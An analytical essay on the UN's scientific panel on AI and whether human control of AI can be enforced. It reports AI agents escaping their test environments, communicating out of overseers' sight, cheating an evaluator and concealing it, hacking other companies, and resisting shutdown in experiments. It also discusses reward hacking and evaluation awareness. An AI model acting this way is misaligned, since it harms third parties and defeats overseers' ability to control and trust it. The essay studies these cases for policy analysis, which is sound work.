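# Can a UN scientific panel on AI make human control of AI systems practical and enforceable?

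## What it would take to enforce human control

On 20 February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that human control of artificial intelligence (AI) must be "a technical reality – not a slogan". He was speaking in New Delhi at an event alongside the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on AI policy. UN News reported in *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026) that he tied the phrase to demands for "meaningful human oversight in every high-stakes decision", including those in justice, healthcare and credit, and for accountability clear enough that nobody could pass responsibility to an algorithm.

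Guterres was presenting the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), whose 40 members the UN General Assembly had appointed earlier that month. Press accounts differ on who was supposed to achieve human control. Arab News' *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) quoted him as saying "Our goal is to make human control a technical reality", and its headline attributed that goal to the Panel. UN News paired the phrase with a remark that "science informs", which makes human control read more like a demand on governments and companies than a task for scientists.

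The UN News version fits the Panel's powers better, because the Panel can only advise. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN meeting of governments that receives its reports, has no enforcement role either. In his address to the Panel's first meeting, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres described its work as a foundation "that others can build on". That leaves open who the others are and what they would have to build before a company faces legal consequences if it cannot control its AI system.

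### Agents and frontier models

A chatbot answers questions, while an AI agent plans and acts towards a goal with little human involvement in the individual steps. Its tools can include a web browser, a programming environment, an entire computer or other agents. An agent repairing a faulty program might read the code, search for similar faults, write a correction, test it, fail and start again before anyone looks at the result. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited research finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could finish had doubled every four to seven months. As tasks grow longer, an agent makes more decisions for each human instruction.

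The most capable agents run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few private firms build these models. The Panel attributes 91% of the "notable" AI models of 2025 to the private sector, though that category includes more than frontier models. Companies therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and the conditions for release. Governments mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

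### Three meanings of human control

Human control is the ability of people to reliably direct, constrain and stop an AI system. Human oversight is the staff, procedures and monitoring software through which they try to exercise that control. A company can have a lot of oversight but little control, for instance if its reviewers approve reports they cannot understand.

People who call for human control can mean different arrangements. Suppose a bank uses AI to handle loan applications. It could have a loan officer approve or reject every application after reading the system's recommendation. It could let the system decide alone while staff watch, overturn decisions that look wrong and switch it off if necessary. Or it could set the system's goals and limits in advance, such as the lending criteria, a maximum loan size and a ban on certain kinds of data, and leave the rest to the system. A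 careful bank would combine all three, but they fail in different ways, and a law that secured one might do nothing to secure the others.

Human approval of each decision is the most familiar arrangement and the closest to what Guterres asked for in New Delhi. It suits decisions that arrive one at a time and affect an identifiable person, who can then ask for reasons and appeal. It works poorly for agents, because an officer who had to approve several hundred small steps an hour would either hold up the work or stop reading. The Panel judges that a human reviewer at the end of a workflow, or even at every step, "does not automatically improve outcomes". It would rather put people where uncertainty is high, where the context or an ethical judgement matters, and where no automatic check exists yet. Extra reviewers would also miss some failures, because steps that look harmless individually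 can combine to cause harm.

The power to intervene requires less human effort, because one supervisor can watch many decisions. But it works only if the supervisor notices trouble in time and the off switch works. Neither is certain with agents. The Panel reports laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. The ability to stop a system is also much less useful when the damage is quick and permanent. The bank can reopen an application that its system wrongly refused, but nobody can recall confidential files once an agent has sent them to a stranger.

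Control through goals and limits needs no person present at the moment of action, so long-running agents depend on it more than on any other arrangement. It works only if the system pursues the goal and keeps to the limits. Researchers call it misalignment when an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with the intentions or limits of the people responsible for it. The Panel's preliminary report states that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence of actual violations is accumulating.

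*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release of 21 September from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, also defines loss of control as a situation where "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The definition concerns people's ability to control a system, so loss of control can exist before anyone comes to harm. The word "reliably" is important. In mid-2026, AI agents under evaluation at the company OpenAI broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People eventually stopped them, but the Panel thought this gave no assurance about the next case, particularly with more capable agents.

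The definition covers rather different ground from the New Delhi remarks. "Direct" and "constrain" correspond to goals and limits, and "stop" to the power to intervene, but the definition does not include approval of each decision. A court that relied on a simple scoring program to set bail, with no judge looking at the result, would fail Guterres's test, even though the program would never resist anyone or escape. An agent that slipped out of a test environment would meet the Panel's definition of loss of control if its operators could not reliably contain it, even if it made no decision about anyone's liberty, health or credit. Anyone drafting a rule on human control has to decide which of these problems the rule should address.

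### Five steps from a finding to a penalty

The speed limit is a familiar case of scientific advice that became enforceable. Researchers study crashes and find that higher speeds make them more frequent and more deadly. A unit, kilometres or miles per hour, gives "fast" the same meaning for everyone. A legislature puts a number of those units into a statute. Police officers point a radar gun at passing cars, and a driver who exceeds the number pays a fine. The same steps, applied to human control of AI, would look roughly like this:

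| Step | On the road | For human control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Studies of speed and crashes | Evidence on when and why people lose the ability to direct, constrain or stop AI systems |
| Measure | Kilometres or miles per hour | A test or quantity that separates adequate control from inadequate control |
| Rule | A statute with a number in it | A legal duty on developers or users to reach the adequate level |
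| Check | A radar gun in the hands of the police | Testing or inspection by someone other than the company |
| Consequence | A fine or the loss of a licence | A fine, an order to withdraw the system, or exclusion from a market |

Different people carry out each step in enforcing a speed limit, and any step can be missing while the others are in place. If crash studies exist but no legislature acts on them, safety campaigns can only urge drivers to slow down. If there is a legal limit but the police can't check speeds, compliance is voluntary. If the police can measure speed but no court will impose a fine, speeding drivers face no penalty.

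The order in the table is not strict. A legislature can ban "excessive" speed without naming a figure, and legislatures often write such rules when they cannot agree on a measure or do not yet have one. But courts then have to decide after each accident what speed was excessive, drivers cannot be sure beforehand what speed is legal, and inspectors have nothing definite to check.

Human control of AI is harder to enforce than a speed limit at nearly every step. Drivers had speedometers to measure their speed, but the Panel reports that human oversight of AI agents is not yet a measurable requirement with concrete expectations about intervention, reversibility and accountability. Police also check speed with their own radar guns, whereas the safety tests for frontier models are largely designed by the companies under evaluation. The Panel concludes that without standardised and independent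 assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave better under test than in use, much as some drivers brake for a speed camera and accelerate afterwards. An honest inspector with full access could therefore still reach the wrong conclusion.

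The finding may come late. Cars changed slowly while crash statistics accumulated. The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI, where policymakers need evidence before making consequential decisions but may not have it until the time to decide has passed. A legislature that waits for proof that control has failed may write its rule for systems that companies have already replaced. If it acts earlier, it risks regulating the wrong thing.

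### Binding rules, voluntary rules and consent

A binding rule is a legal duty, and breaking it has legal consequences. A voluntary rule is a commitment or guideline that a company or government can drop without breaking the law, though it may lose reputation or customers. For example, a driver might promise his family to stay below a certain speed. He may keep that promise, and it may be stricter than the legal limit, but the police cannot fine him for breaking it.

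Much of the existing control over AI is voluntary. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report from the UN AI Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, says of existing arrangements, "Compliance often rests on voluntarism; practice belies rhetoric." Two years later, the Panel found that leading developers had begun to restrict the release of models that crossed certain risk thresholds. That is a real constraint, and it may have kept some dangerous systems off the market. But the developers define the thresholds, and the Panel found no standard method of evaluation and no outside verification. A developer can therefore relax its thresholds when a competitor releases a better model.

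The line between binding and voluntary rules is less clear in practice. A voluntary standard becomes binding if a statute or contract requires people to follow it, and many technical standards have entered the law that way. A binding rule can also have little effect, because it is too vague to breach or because nobody checks compliance. A voluntary scheme that gave outside inspectors real access could restrain a company more than a statute without inspectors, at least while the company chose to stay in it.

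A further obstacle between countries is that no parliament can bind states the way a national parliament binds citizens who oppose its laws. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, which they usually do by signing and then ratifying it. States can often attach reservations when they join, and many treaties let them leave. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, but states consent to that power when they join the UN, and any of the five permanent members can veto its use.

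A treaty on AI would ordinarily place duties on states, and each state would then have to pass its own law for the companies within its reach. For example, a treaty might require every developer to be able to shut down any agent it operates. If country A ratifies the treaty, turns it into a statute, gives an agency the power to test shutdown procedures and sets a fine, developers in country A have a binding duty. A developer in country B, which stayed out, has no such duty at home and must meet the requirement only if it wants to do business in country A and country A's law covers foreign suppliers. Rules are therefore needed both between governments and inside each country. Checks are also needed at both levels, because the agency inspects companies and the other parties to the treaty need some way of knowing whether the agency does its job.

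Enforcement therefore depends far more on the consent of a few states than on that of the rest. In *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (2026), Guterres argued that neither a small group of states nor "a few billionaires" should settle where AI goes. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, gave his government's position at the same summit: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (The Star, *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit*, 2026). By the Panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. If every state except those two ratified a treaty on human control, 94 of that year's 107 notable models would have come from countries with no duties under it.

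## The UN panel: what it may do and how it is built

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement of common aims. An annex, the Global Digital Compact, contained the decision to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue alongside it, much as the UN's temporary Advisory Body on AI had proposed. Diplomats led by Spain and Costa Rica spent most of the next year working out who would sit on the Panel, what it could do and who would supervise it. The UN General Assembly adopted their text without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

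The choice of members was more contentious. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the cultural agency UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. On 4 February 2026 Guterres put forward 40 names, 19 women and 21 men, according to Lennon's *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*. Eight days later the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

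The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Its speaker, Lauren Lovelace, added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Associated Press reported. She also complained about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The resolution gives the Panel no authority over AI, so her objection to ceding authority applies more to where UN work on AI might lead than to what the Panel can do now. Ukraine also objected to the selection. It supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whose senior post at a state-owned bank it regarded as a potential conflict of interest.

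The panel first met on 3 March. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva.

### What the resolution allows

The Panel's main product is an annual summary report, which it presents at the Global Dialogue. The report synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel can also publish thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary, form working groups, consult outside experts informally and brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its only other function is to elect its own officers. The resolution does not empower it to demand data from a company, inspect a laboratory, test a model or set a technical standard.

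The negotiators had considered a somewhat more active body. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised the first consultations in February, included "horizon scanning", early warnings about fast-moving technologies and the power to start targeted research on gaps in countries' capacity. The International Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for a clear statement that the Panel would only collect and explain existing research, not conduct its own. The final wording comes close to that, though the Chamber's request may not be the reason. The Panel therefore has no mandate to commission an experiment on whether AI agents accept being shut down, and has to wait until somebody else runs one and publishes the result.

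Thematic briefs restore part of what the early paper called early warning, because they have no fixed subject or timetable. The Panel used this freedom in September 2026 for its brief on loss of control. The Panel can produce briefs quickly, but Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, notes that they undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report (Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*).

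The reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At the launch on 1 July, according to the UN transcript, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa thought the restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Another reporter objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing a problem without telling governments what to do, and that it hadn't worked. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue has the political mandate, and that he and other scientists remain free to argue for policies outside the Panel. His answer relies heavily on the Dialogue, which under the resolution is a platform for discussion that meets for up to two days a year.

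The boundary between findings and prescriptions is hard to keep in practice. The Panel could report that no existing test can show that a particular agent will accept a shutdown order. Many readers would conclude that companies should not release the agent until such a test exists, but it would be a prescription if the Panel said so. The preliminary report sometimes comes close to prescribing. In it, the Panel describes a "balanced approach" to AI governance as a mixture of binding law and voluntary measures, and calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option".

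The Panel's mandate excludes military AI, and the exclusion grew firmer during the talks. In the June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military domain" described only the scope of the Global Digital Compact. The next draft excluded military development and use from the resolution itself. The adopted version limits the activities of both the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters. The Panel therefore left autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks out of its first report.

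The mandate may also be short-lived. The resolution lets the General Assembly decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, in 2027. The current members' appointments run until February 2029, so the mandate could end before their terms do. The UN's FAQ nonetheless describes the Panel as a standing mechanism, in contrast to the temporary Advisory Body (United Nations).

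### The dispute over independence

Governments agreed that the Panel should be independent but disagreed about whether that included independence from governments. In Oweke's account, developing countries wanted a light link through which states could give administrative and governance guidance, and a larger say in nominating experts. Richer states "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Ressa later explained the sensitivity to the General Assembly by saying that poorer countries know what it means to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect (the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)). These countries have no assurance that anyone will study their problems if scientists alone choose the questions, but letting governments guide the scientists gives a government that dislikes a finding a way to weaken it.

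The compromise gave member states some influence over who joins the Panel. Under the UN's June draft, the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by member states. The July draft dropped that phrase, and the adopted resolution restored it. The resolution also allows no more than two members of any one nationality; the July draft had applied that limit only to people from the same institution. After members join, states can give their views at the briefings in New York, but they have no vote on what the Panel writes.

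The resolution has no rules for how the Panel should review drafts, choose evidence or resolve disagreements. Oweke attributes the omission to political expediency, since governments could not agree on detailed principles. In his reading, setting the rules falls to the Panel's officers, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. On the day of the appointment vote, the United Kingdom's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the result. Bengio has experience of such an arrangement because he also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that the British government commissioned. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page sets out principles and procedures for that report's expert advisers.

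Governments have a much larger role in the two bodies that Oweke uses for comparison, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, than in the AI Panel. Each has a plenary of all member states that decides the rules of procedure. Governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts are responsible for assessing the evidence. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each cycle of reports, and IPBES takes three. The AI Panel took four months from its first meeting to its first report. Bengio said at the launch that people who had seen the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised the AI Panel to keep science and policy separate.

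This is a considerable advantage for a fast-moving technology, because a six-year cycle would have produced findings about models that nobody used any longer. But government approval is also useful, because a government that has accepted a sentence in a summary finds it awkward to dispute that sentence in treaty talks. No government has accepted anything in the Panel's preliminary report. The Panel states in a disclaimer that the text doesn't represent the views of the UN or any government, and that it doesn't change any state's position on multilateral agreements. Anyone who wanted to base a rule on one of the report's findings would first have to persuade governments of the finding.

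### How the Panel wrote its first report

Bengio described how the Panel worked to the General Assembly on 19 June. The Panel divided its subject into seven themes, from AI science to human rights, and members ranked the working groups they thought they could contribute to most. All members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the content. At a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, the members formed a small editorial group to make urgent decisions about the text, with at least one volunteer from each working group. The members also held more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half.

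The Panel's preliminary report uses figures only up to May 2026, and the Panel planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards. The first full annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The 40 members say they broadly agree with the preliminary report's findings, but they need not endorse every point.

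Ressa told the Assembly that a text which 40 people must accept moves towards the centre, because the most disputed findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the outcome "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The need for agreement makes the report's warnings harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few alarmed scientists, but it also hides disagreements that a regulator would want to know about. If 38 members thought a danger serious and two did not, readers would see only wording that all 40 could tolerate.

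Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made a similar criticism in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a week after the preliminary report was published. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. They pointed out that the Panel describes its task as documenting both consensus and disagreement, yet presents a smoothed consensus and gives no method for reaching it. They wanted competing positions set side by side, with consistent language for the strength of the evidence. They also found that the report's claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, although the Panel itself treats developers' self-assessment as a weakness. A body confined to existing research can't entirely avoid relying on such evidence,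 because the companies have the best access to their own models. It could still tell readers which findings depend on company evidence and how it allowed for that.

### Members' interests

The negotiators were less divided over the aim of making the Panel independent of technology companies. But Oweke doubts that the Panel can achieve this, because four of its 40 members hold their primary posts at large US technology firms. The Panel's *Panel Members* page lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Members with other business ties include Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and Román Orús, a co-founder of Multiverse Computing. Most of the rest work at universities and research institutes.

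During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended experts "with no direct ties to either industry or government". The United Nations University (2025) was less strict, saying that such bodies need knowledge from the private sector but should obtain it in ways that avoid conflicts of interest. Many of the people who know most about how frontier models behave work for the companies that build them, so a panel without any of them might miss things that insiders regard as obvious.

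The resolution relies on disclosure to manage conflicts of interest. Candidates must declare all financial, professional and personal conflicts when they are nominated, and members must keep their declarations current. The June draft had only encouraged candidates to declare their interests. However, the adopted text doesn't require the UN to publish the declarations, and it has no rule about when a member should withdraw from a discussion.

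The Panel responds to doubts about its independence by saying that members serve in a personal capacity. As UN "experts on mission", all of them have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Ressa acknowledged in June that the members had felt the pull of governments and of a field heavily funded by industry, but said that they had "held the line". The promise covers only instructions, and a company scientist can see without being told which conclusions would hurt the employer.

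When Tucker and colleagues examined the preliminary report in July, they found no declarations of individual members' interests, though they said this was not evidence of capture. Among other bodies, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the climate panel has a standing committee review confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues want the AI Panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a committee with rules for recusal.

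The issue came up again on 25 September in the British outlet Byline Times. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assesses, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's funder is less direct than a salary from the company, and it does not show that anyone altered a finding. But the Panel can only persuade, and a government or company that dislikes its conclusions can now cite the acknowledgement instead of answering the evidence.

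### Money and staff

The Panel has no guaranteed budget of its own. The resolution directs the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions from states, companies, foundations and others, provided the contributions are public, so an AI company could become a donor. The preliminary report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as having given money and help in kind, but gives no amounts. Tucker and colleagues find that list awkward given the Panel's warnings about the concentration of AI in rich countries and firms. They recommend pooling funds so that nobody can link a government's gift to a particular piece of work. In his June briefing, Bengio asked member states to pay for more in-person meetings.

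The Panel's staff come from the UN system. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, headed by Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat and handles logistics, fundraising and communications. Nine rapporteurs come from other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office. Three people from the United Nations University help draft and edit. These three answer to the Panel on the content of its texts and to the university on administrative matters. This arrangement is meant to keep UN officials from shaping the findings.

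The panel's secretariat is housed in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to give it to that office and preferred to draw on a working group of many UN agencies, partly because those agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor money. The office also helped review the candidates for membership. Tucker and colleagues therefore ask for a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, since the office has policy aims of its own.

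### How far the mandate reaches

The resolution fully covers only one of the five steps from scientific advice to enforcement, the finding, and only for civilian AI and on the basis of research done by others. It partly covers the second step, the measure. The Panel can compare existing tests for human control and report where they fail, as it began to do in July, but it cannot adopt one as a standard. A regulator could take a measure from a Panel report and write it into law, but would have to make and defend that choice itself.

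The resolution provides only for consultation on the third step, the rule. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, as input to the review of the Compact. The July draft went further and provided for negotiations on a declaration, but neither version would have created a binding rule. The resolution contains no provisions on checks or consequences. A company that refused to answer the Panel's questions, or a state that ignored the Panel's report, would breach no duty under the resolution.

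## The panel's first brief on losing control of AI agents

The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, less than three months after its preliminary report. The brief examines one event, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Companies and governments already knew about the problem, and the Panel can only review evidence that others collect. The brief was its first chance to show what it could add under that limit.

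### The incident and what the Panel could see of it

A summary accompanying the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes what AI agents did between May and July 2026 while OpenAI was training and evaluating them on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got past restrictions on their network access, communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company. No person directed the individual steps. The Decoder reported that the agents were trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

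The public learned of this in stages. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report from late July that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also breached several other public services. It published a technical report on 26 August, though *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that some matters remained undisclosed.

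An outside investigation appeared on the same day. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their text, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text says so. Earlier accounts had described one or two agents, but the investigators found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days in July. About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If the Panel had written its brief in early August, it would have described a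 much smaller event.

The Panel had no access of its own and worked from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. Redwood Research, which published the same report as METR, says the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so the Panel's account of May and most of June presumably relies on what the companies chose to publish.

### Three conditions

The Panel's explanation starts from researchers' long-standing warning that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that lets it act. In the Panel's press release, Bengio said that all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

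A misaligned goal can arise unintentionally in training. Developers reward an agent for results, usually with a score, and the score never exactly matches what they want. The agent may learn to raise the score without doing the task properly, like a student who steals the answer key. Researchers call this reward hacking. The agent may also learn to interfere with the process that produces the score, like a student who alters the mark in the teacher's register. Researchers call this reward tampering.

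The other two conditions are easier to recognise in this case. The agents could break into computers because OpenAI was training and testing them on that kind of work. The restrictions in their environment failed to contain them, and OpenAI's staff were slow to notice.

If all three conditions are necessary, removing any one should prevent this kind of failure. The environment looks easiest to fix, and the Panel accepts that the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". But it is more concerned about the agents' goals. Current training methods can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Better barriers help only while agents can't get round them. More capable agents are more likely to do so, because capability helps a misaligned agent find loopholes and hide.

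The Panel therefore takes little comfort from people having stopped the agents. Those agents had left enough traces for somebody to notice, so stopping them is little evidence that people could stop agents that leave fewer. There have also been similar incidents elsewhere. Anthropic, a rival developer, said in July that its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the infrastructure of three organisations after leaving its test environments, according to Gizmodo. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in the same month that a model had tried to break into the institute's own evaluation system to find answers, Porcaro notes.

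The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It acknowledges that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and it finds no reliable estimate. It also does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. Bengio went further at a meeting at UN headquarters in the week of the brief. He said it was "almost certain" that some AIs would get through human defences if capabilities kept growing and nobody solved alignment, according to a Manila Times story, *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). This was his own conditional forecast, but a diplomat who heard it from the Panel's co-chair could easily have taken it for one of the Panel's findings.

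In comments that the Millennium Project (2026) published in May, Bengio said that Panel members were much more worried about current harms, inequality and human rights, and that some had resisted including more hypothetical dangers. He expected the preliminary report to mention AI deception but not loss of control as a plausible consequence. Four months later, however, the Panel published a brief specifically on loss of control. The incident probably prompted this change, because loss of control was no longer only hypothetical.

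### Options without recommendations

The Panel also warns that a failure at one company can do damage at others and abroad, and that each organisation or country, looking only at its own incidents, will miss some of the patterns. It suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It then reviews what other dangerous industries do, as options for decision-makers, with aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as its main examples. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who spoke in the press release, named three practices that such industries use:

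- Incident reporting, in which operators report failures and near misses so that others can learn from them. Airlines do this, and a fault that looks like bad luck to one airline may turn out to be a pattern across twenty.
- Independent scrutiny by people who don't answer to the operator.
- Layered safeguards, often called defence in depth. A nuclear plant has several barriers between its fuel and the public, so that no single failure releases radiation.

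Lu added that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. With layered safeguards, engineers can calculate how often two barriers will fail together if the failures are mostly accidents, because causes such as corrosion aren't directed at weak points. But an agent that understands its safeguards might search for a path through all of them, so that several barriers fail for the same reason.

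The Panel recommends none of these practices, in line with its non-prescriptive mandate. However, Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story from the first day of coverage, reported that the Panel had "called" for safeguards to be adapted. This wording is partly understandable, because Lu's statement includes the words "We need to adapt existing safeguards".

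### Misalignment or misconduct?

Two weeks after the brief's publication, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accused the Panel of treating corporate misconduct as a technical problem. They argue that the agents did not malfunction, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and hardly enforces any norms. They would rather ask who built and ran the system, and what incentive those people had to neglect security engineering.

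The facts support this argument well. OpenAI ran hundreds of agents with hacking skills behind restrictions that did not hold, and it took nearly a week to realise that the intruders were its own agents. If a chemical firm's waste had leaked onto a neighbour's land and the neighbour had called the police before the firm noticed, most people would first ask whether the firm had been careless. The choice of explanation also affects who has to act. Courts and regulators could deal with a careless company now, whereas misalignment is a research problem that may take years to solve, and many of the researchers work for the companies concerned.

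Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. The Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, but elsewhere it describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of their group. The critics reply that a model's written reasoning is only text that is plausible given its training data and input, and is not evidence of a motive. This criticism is fair for some of the Panel's sentences, but the Panel's central argument does not depend on motives. An agent that keeps using forbidden methods to raise its score is dangerous whether or not it has motives. The critics themselves say that shortcuts follow from the way a company sets up the task, which is close to what the Panel calls reward hacking.

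Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a related complaint in July about the preliminary report's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored "designed to operate" in 2024, but the Panel left it out again, describing machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The Panel's definition therefore leaves out the people who build the systems, and Salvaggio expects governments that rely on it to overlook them too.

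That may overstate the effect of a definition. The AI Act's definition does not mention people either, but other articles of the Act place duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems. The 2019 wording would also be a poor fit for the Hugging Face incident, since nobody is known to have given the agents the objective of breaking in. Salvaggio himself quotes a line in which the Panel identifies "design and deployment decisions" as the primary drivers of harm from systems that influence people.

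In the brief, the Panel similarly writes that the agents' behaviours "follow from deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", including the access a company grants and the controls it sets up. It also calls civil liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs of unsafe activity. Tucker and colleagues quote both passages but find that the Panel focuses mostly on alignment and technical controls. They are probably right about the emphasis, though the Panel did not leave companies out altogether.

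The two explanations are compatible. When a lorry's brakes fail, an engineer can trace the fault in the metal and a court can still make the haulier pay for skipping inspections. The harder disagreement is over whether liability could achieve what the Panel's critics want.

### Liability as an alternative to technical rules

A technical rule requires someone to define adequate control in advance, whereas liability lets a court decide after the harm whether the company must pay. That prospect gives companies a reason to be careful. Liability suits a field without an agreed measure of control, and it leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the system best. *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026) reports that experts in Geneva debated legal responsibility for AI harm on 7 July, the second day of the Global Dialogue. That date falls within the period METR later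 investigated, so OpenAI's agents may well have been active during the debate.

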